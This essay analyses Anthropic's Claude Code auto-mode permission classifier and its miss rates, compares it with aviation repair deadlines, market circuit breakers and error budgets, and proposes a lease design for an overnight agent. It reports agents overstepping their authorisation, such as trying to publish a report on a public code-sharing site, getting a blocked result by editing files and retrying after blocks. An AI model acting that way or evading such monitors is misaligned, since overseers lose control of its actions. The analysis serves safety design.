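Anthropic designed the study and was about to change its product in the direction the results favoured. The testers also weren't risking their own work. A developer whose only copy of a project is on the machine might read approval prompts more carefully than someone paid to finish a task.

The choice of test commands matters even more. A classifier is well suited to catching "clearly dangerous" commands, but many real accidents involve an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier in April on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, scale or risk vague. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

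Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, and an agent that can't use the normal command for a job can sometimes get the same result by editing a file. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. These cases were deliberately hard, and Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. They also didn't test people on the same cases, so a tired human might have done no better.

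People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The 34 who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The requests were few and in plain language.

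Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to the *Reframing* review, and reading it may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a program. The command is routine, but the project includes a malicious component that reads the user's secret login key during the build. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, because even a rested developer could read that prompt carefully and approve it without knowing what the command will do.

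### How automatic review works

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since extended this default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, and those who had already chosen another setting kept it.

The agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which checks for anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

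In one case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt.

The version Anthropic launched in March worked in two stages. A fast filter erred toward blocking, and a slower check reconsidered whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted.

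| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the product far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. In a million actions of which 100 are dangerous, the fast filter alone would stop about ten more of the dangerous ones, but it would also wrongly block about 81,000 more safe ones, or roughly 7,800 for each extra dangerous action stopped. A false block usually means only a retry, so some companies with a lot to lose might reasonably prefer the fast filter alone.

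The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 52, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", which means to tidy a proposed code change, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

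### When the reviewer fails

If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If auto mode isn't available when a session starts, the session starts with manual approval. Claude Code also returns to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. All of these measures are restrictive, though the last relies on the user's attention, which Anthropic had just found to be inadequate.

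That person may be less fatigued than the testers, having seen few prompts that day. But in another part of Yan's study, an AI reviewer handled the routine actions and referred every overreaching one to a human, and people still approved 46% of the referred actions. In Claude Code, approving the action also switches automatic review back on.

With nobody at the keyboard, there is no one to fall back on. In March, Anthropic said that repeated blocks would end an unattended run. Anthropic's current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This spares the overnight agent from losing a night's work to a few false blocks, but it also gives the agent more attempts. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts, each independently of the others, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through in three tries and a 98% chance in 20. Real attempts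 at the same thing aren't independent, and Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block. Even so, the limit of three was a useful tripwire, and an unattended run is where the company most needs one. (Unattended runs start in auto mode only if someone chooses it. Otherwise, Claude Code denies whatever nobody has approved in advance.)

### A relaxed safeguard or a working one

A critic could fairly say that Anthropic removed a human check because it got in the way. The company wanted people to leave its newest models running for hours, and it reported that users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. In March it had admitted that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

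But for many users, the human check was mostly a formality. Auto mode also restores some restrictions that users had removed, because it ignores their broadest rules, such as those approving anything run through Python. Anthropic reports similar results in real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous jobs.

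Automatic review could make the most careful users less safe even if it makes most users safer. Suppose one tester in seven had read every prompt and stopped every dangerous command, while the rest had stopped none. The average would be about 14%, close to what Anthropic found. Automatic review would lower the careful testers' rate from 100% to 89% and raise everyone else's from zero to the same level. On the available evidence, most users are probably safer with the new default, although the estimated size of the gain comes largely from Anthropic's own figures. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about the security of coding agents, agreed that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation.

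Users also lose sight of some decisions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that the commercial products often made people choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they could not inspect and had little control over. Users can, however, turn off Claude Code's auto mode. When the researchers set a permission to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's ordinary chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking.

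Claude Code lists the actions it has recently blocked, so a user can spot a mistaken block and overrule it. Wrongly allowed actions prompt few complaints, so the classifier will gradually become more permissive if Anthropic adjusts it mainly in response to complaints. Planting dangerous commands at regular intervals, as the August study did once, would show whether this was happening.

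## What makes a restrictive default hold under pressure

A quarter of Claude Code sessions began with the approval prompts off because users could avoid dozens of interruptions by changing one setting. An operator deciding whether to work around any other control faces a similar choice. Let N be the number of false trips a year, C the cost of each, W the cost of the workaround, d the chance that somebody detects it and F the penalty if they do. The workaround pays when

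NC > W + dF.

Suppose the on-call engineer sleeps through the midnight check 12 times a year, and each time the overnight agent loses a night's work worth $50,000. A script that confirms for her would cost $2,000 to write, with a 10% chance that a customer finds out and cancels a $500,000 contract. The script would save the company $600,000 a year at an expected cost of $52,000, so the check probably won't last.

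| Design change | Term | Saved by the script | Cost of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $600,000 | $52,000 |
| A second engineer backs up the first, leaving 3 false trips | N | $150,000 | $52,000 |
| The agent keeps testing fixes after midnight, so a trip costs $5,000 | C | $60,000 | $52,000 |
| Confirming takes a physical key, so faking it costs $100,000 | W | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| An auditor compares confirmations with staff records, raising detection to 80% | d | $600,000 | $402,000 |
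| The contract at risk is worth $2 million | F | $600,000 | $202,000 |
| Second engineer and continued testing together | N and C | $15,000 | $52,000 |

No single change is enough to make the script not worth using, though letting the agent keep testing comes close. Combining that with the second engineer is enough. The penalty alone would have the same effect only if the company risked losing a contract worth nearly $6 million.

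The engineer doesn't lose $50,000 when the agent stops, but she has her own reason to write the script. She has to stay up until midnight about 250 times a year, even when nothing trips. If a full night's sleep is worth $50 to her, the script is worth about $12,500 a year to her. A design that deters the company can therefore fail to deter the person who operates it.

The formula also leaves out habit. Once the script exists, W is already spent, and people may keep using it long after the false trips have stopped. Professional norms can discourage bypassing the control or encourage it, since some engineers would never fake a confirmation and others would be ashamed to hold up the work. C is higher if customers would leave for rivals during a stoppage. The operator would bear some of the harm that the control prevents, but may count that harm as zero if it has never seen it happen.

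### Aircraft that fly with a known fault

In the United States, an airliner normally can't take off with broken equipment that its certified design requires. The exceptions are in a minimum equipment list, which the airline writes and the Federal Aviation Administration approves. If a required item breaks and isn't on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground until somebody fixes it.

The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how the exceptions work. An aircraft with broken de-icing equipment might still fly where there is no ice. The airline has to ground the aircraft if it hasn't repaired a category B item within three days, a category C item within ten or a category D item within 120, not counting the day the fault was recorded. Category A items have their own limits.

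The airline can extend a three-day or ten-day limit once without the FAA's approval, by up to the original length. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw this privilege from an airline that abuses it. Any further extension needs approval.

Airlines use these lists constantly. *FAA’s Oversight of American Airlines’ Maintenance Programs* (2010), an audit by the US transport department's Inspector General, found that American had an average of 298 postponed repairs open each day in 2004 and 394 in early 2008. The average per aircraft rose from 0.42 to 0.60 over that period, then fell back to 0.42 by late 2009. No rule limits how many repairs an airline can postpone. American had reported at least 13 misuses of its lists since January 2007, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a $4.1 million penalty over another case, which American disputed.

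Airlines seem to meet the deadlines reliably. *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers 10,683 inspections of parked aircraft. Inspectors found six postponed repairs still open after their deadline and two that the operator had finished late while continuing to fly the aircraft. If the inspected aircraft had as many open repairs on average as American's did in 2009, they had about 4,500, of which about one in 750 was overdue.

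But the same inspectors recorded 221 cases in which people knew of a defect and hadn't reported or assessed it. In another 604, they found no evidence that anyone had identified or was monitoring a significant defect. Many of these were probably oversights, but the time allowed for repair starts only when someone records the fault, which gives a busy airline a reason not to record it.

*Aircraft being allowed to fly with known technical issues*, a confidential report published in 2016 by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), contains an allegation that managers told pilots not to log defects because an aircraft might be grounded if parts didn't arrive in time. Crews supposedly warned the next crew informally instead. The operator replied that its manual required pilots to log every defect and that its records showed no unsafe flights. The regulator thought the reply adequate, but searching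 the records would be unlikely to reveal faults that nobody had recorded.

Pilots can also delay logging a defect until it is convenient. Business Standard's *Airline passengers at risk as pilots ignore defect* (2008) describes a check by a world body of maintenance engineers. One engineer reviewed 40 logbooks covering more than 3,000 flights and found that pilots had reported 90% of defects after the homebound flight or at the end of the day. On a simple out-and-back route, half of all flights are homebound, so honest reporting would give about 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the engineers had an interest in the result.

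### Markets that stop when prices fall

US stock markets stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), in which the US markets regulator, the SEC, made these rules permanent, describes no power to waive a halt on the day. Exchanges need the SEC's approval to change the thresholds, which were unchanged in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

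These circuit breakers stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and March 2022. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, equal to about 12% and 19%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but the market reached both on 27 October 1997, with falls of about 4.5% and 7%. The industry thought neither fall justified a halt. The SEC switched to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10%, which proved too high to halt trading during a sudden 9% crash in May 2010. The present thresholds date from 2012.

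The US stock market's 7% circuit breaker was first tested in March 2020, when it tripped four times in eight trading days. Every share stopped trading promptly. A few options and futures kept trading briefly, apparently because of slow computer systems rather than evasion, and exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades.

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, pushing prices down faster. Evidence from China led an advisory group to recommend in 2016 that the United States move its first threshold to 10%. An industry study of the March 2020 halts found no sign of the effect at 7% or 13%, although the index fell further after each halt, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close.

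The exchanges also concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive, because three of the four halts came at the start of the day, when there was little earlier trading to compare, and prices usually become steadier after the opening anyway. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm. A rule can evidently last for decades without proof that it works, as long as it rarely does much harm.

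(Circuit breakers are less restrictive than they look, because a halt depends on somebody calculating the index. S&P does this at three separate sites, but in 2022 it had no fully independent backup. If the calculation stopped during a crash, the breaker might never trip.)

### Releases that stop after too many failures

Software companies have a similar rule for their own products. Google's template, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), uses the example of an online game that is supposed to answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. When failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team releases only security fixes and the most urgent repairs until they are back within it. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what to do.

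Restricting software changes targets a common cause of outages, since these changes cause roughly 70% of them, according to Thurgood's template. The restriction also gives developers who want to release new features a reason to care about reliability.

Google engineers Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) call a release freeze a last resort in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*. One bad day could use up the whole month's error budget and freeze releases for a month, which they say "may not be acceptable". They suggest milder steps first, such as raising the share of work spent on reliability from 5% to 50%. In one of Google Cloud's examples, engineers spend a week investigating an unexplained outage before they pause new features.

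Some companies also give product managers a "silver bullet", a limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze. To discourage its use, Hilton and colleagues recommend that the company count each use as a failure and investigate how to avoid another.

Freezes can cause failures of their own. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and then reach users all at once, so Hilton and colleagues expect an unusually large number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze. They also recommend counting the budget over a rolling 30 days rather than resetting it each calendar month. With a monthly reset, an outage on the 1st could stop releases for weeks, while the same outage on the 28th might not stop them at all.

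Neither Thurgood nor Hilton and colleagues report how often teams freeze releases or use silver bullets. The evidence that error budgets hold under pressure is therefore much weaker than the evidence that repair deadlines or market halts do.

### Testing six conditions

Six features might explain why these rules have lasted. Rules that collapsed may have shared some of them, so each feature needs checking against cases where it was missing or didn't help.

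Frequent trips can be tolerable if each one causes little loss, because the formula depends on the product NC. Airlines live with hundreds of postponed repairs at a time because each one usually costs them little. The 1997 market halts suggest that a control should still have few false trips. They came at falls that traders thought unremarkable, and within six months the SEC had approved new triggers. When trips are rare, though, nobody knows whether the control still works, so large trading firms have to take part in a test of the circuit breakers every year.

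A fallback that removes only some capability is less disruptive each time it is triggered. An airline would fight much harder against a rule that grounded every aircraft with a broken landing light than against one that limited those aircraft to daylight flights. The danger is that operators can become comfortable with the fallback and leave faults unrepaired. At American Airlines, the number of open repairs per aircraft rose by about 40% in four years, and one missing part can make another more important. A full stop can also hold up under pressure if it is short. A market halt stops all trading in shares, but the rule has lasted because each halt is brief.

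People also need a quick, legitimate way to get an exception, or they will bypass the restriction. Each exception should expire automatically, as an airline's extension does, but expiry alone isn't enough. NASA's waivers for the shuttle's booster joint each covered a single flight, and a manager signed six in a row. The airline rule guards against this by sending the second request to someone else.

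The person who decides whether to relax a restriction should not lose anything from delay. An FAA inspector doesn't lose money when an aircraft misses a flight, but that independence is of little use without enough staff. American's equipment-list programme went almost seven years without an inspection that was due every five. Fortune (2026) reported that too few staff and high turnover had hindered the FAA's oversight of United's maintenance, and AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* gave the vacancy rate as 33%. Another audit, quoted by ch-aviation, found that the regional airline SkyWest was "inappropriately deferring maintenance" on listed items. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA had left a different SkyWest maintenance problem unresolved for more than four years. A decision-maker who loses nothing from delay may also refuse too readily, which gives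 operators more reason to bypass them.

A visible record of bypasses raises the chance of detection, and European inspectors found very few overdue repairs among those that had been logged. But such a record misses the unreported defects, and if a log entry can ground an aircraft, checking the log more strictly may only lead to fewer entries. It helps to have a record that the operator doesn't write, such as the engine data that led one manufacturer to discover a serious fault in the Australian case. The operator grounded that aircraft in the middle of a flight.

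Finally, a rule is easier to keep if it binds competitors equally. A market-wide halt closes every American exchange, so none can win business by staying open. Some companies may still break a shared rule, however. The engineers who checked logbooks said they had found late reporting at both major and budget airlines, so an honest airline might have been at a disadvantage. Error budgets can work without a shared rule. A company can adopt one even if its rivals don't, because unreliable software loses customers anyway.

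### A specification for the overnight agent

The company could combine these lessons in a lease that people have less reason to defeat.

| Part | Rule | Pressure it relieves |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Access to the live service ends at 5 p.m. each day, or after 50 changes if that comes first | The engineer renews while she is awake and at work |
| Renewal test | The monitor's log is complete, the monitor has caught a harmless planted change, and the engineer has reviewed the three riskiest changes | She reads three items instead of hundreds |
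| Fallback | The agent writes and tests fixes, which wait for approval; the current software keeps serving customers | A false trip costs about $5,000 |
| Exception | A duty manager from another team can grant one extension of up to 24 hours; the head of security must approve a second; no answer means no | Urgent fixes have a legal route |
| Log | The live service records every change, and an auditor matches each one to a valid lease every month | Work that moves to another agent or account still shows up |
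| Drill | Once a quarter, the company lets the lease lapse and staff deploy an urgent fix by hand | Staff keep their skills, and the company learns what a trip really costs |

Moving the agent's lease renewal from midnight to 5 p.m. keeps the lease the same length but leaves nobody watching at night. The agent therefore still needs the monitor's heartbeat signal, and it loses access within seconds if the signal stops. The agent could also reach its 50-change limit at 3 a.m. on a busy night. If that happens often, the company should find out why before raising the limit.

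The planted change should look dangerous to the monitor but do nothing if it gets through, and the engineer shouldn't know which change it is. The auditor should also compare the exceptions with the original rule. If the duty manager grants an exception every Friday for the same routine job, the company should either write that job into the lease, with its own safeguards, or stop doing the job on Fridays.

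With three false trips a year at $5,000 each, a workaround would save $15,000. Faking a confirmation would cost $100,000 to arrange, plus an 80% chance of being caught by the auditor and losing the same $500,000 contract, for an expected cost of $500,000. These figures are guesses, but the workaround would still lose money if they were off by a wide margin.

The margin disappears if the agent takes on more work. Once it handles orders and refunds, a stop might cost $1 million, so three false trips would cost $3 million. A workaround would then save six times what it costs, even though the lease had not changed. The company should repeat the calculation whenever it gives the agent a new job, and build the fallback for that job before customers depend on it.

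### The hardest condition for AI developers

A frontier AI developer could adopt most of this specification alone, but it can't make its competitors stop when it stops. It could run drills, publish its exceptions and pay outsiders to make the decisions. Finding outsiders with enough expertise and access would be hard, but money and a change in the law would help.

This changes how much a developer loses from every long restriction. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and has to pause for six weeks. It loses half its lead if they keep working at the same pace, but none if they pause for the same six weeks. The false trip is the same either way, but C is much larger when rivals keep working, and the developer can't remove that difference by improving its own monitor. Anthropic cited rivals' conduct as a reason for dropping its unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models.

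Rivalry also affects how much authority developers and their customers give AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in higher-stakes work and to give it broader permissions. They recommend restricting each system to the permissions its task requires, but a company that does this may lose a contract to a competitor that doesn't.

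The SEC can stop every American stock exchange at once, and the FAA can hold every American airline to the same repair deadlines. No regulator has that authority over both American and Chinese AI developers. Even under a federal law, the remaining pressure would depend on how far behind the Chinese developers were and how far behind the American companies believed them to be.
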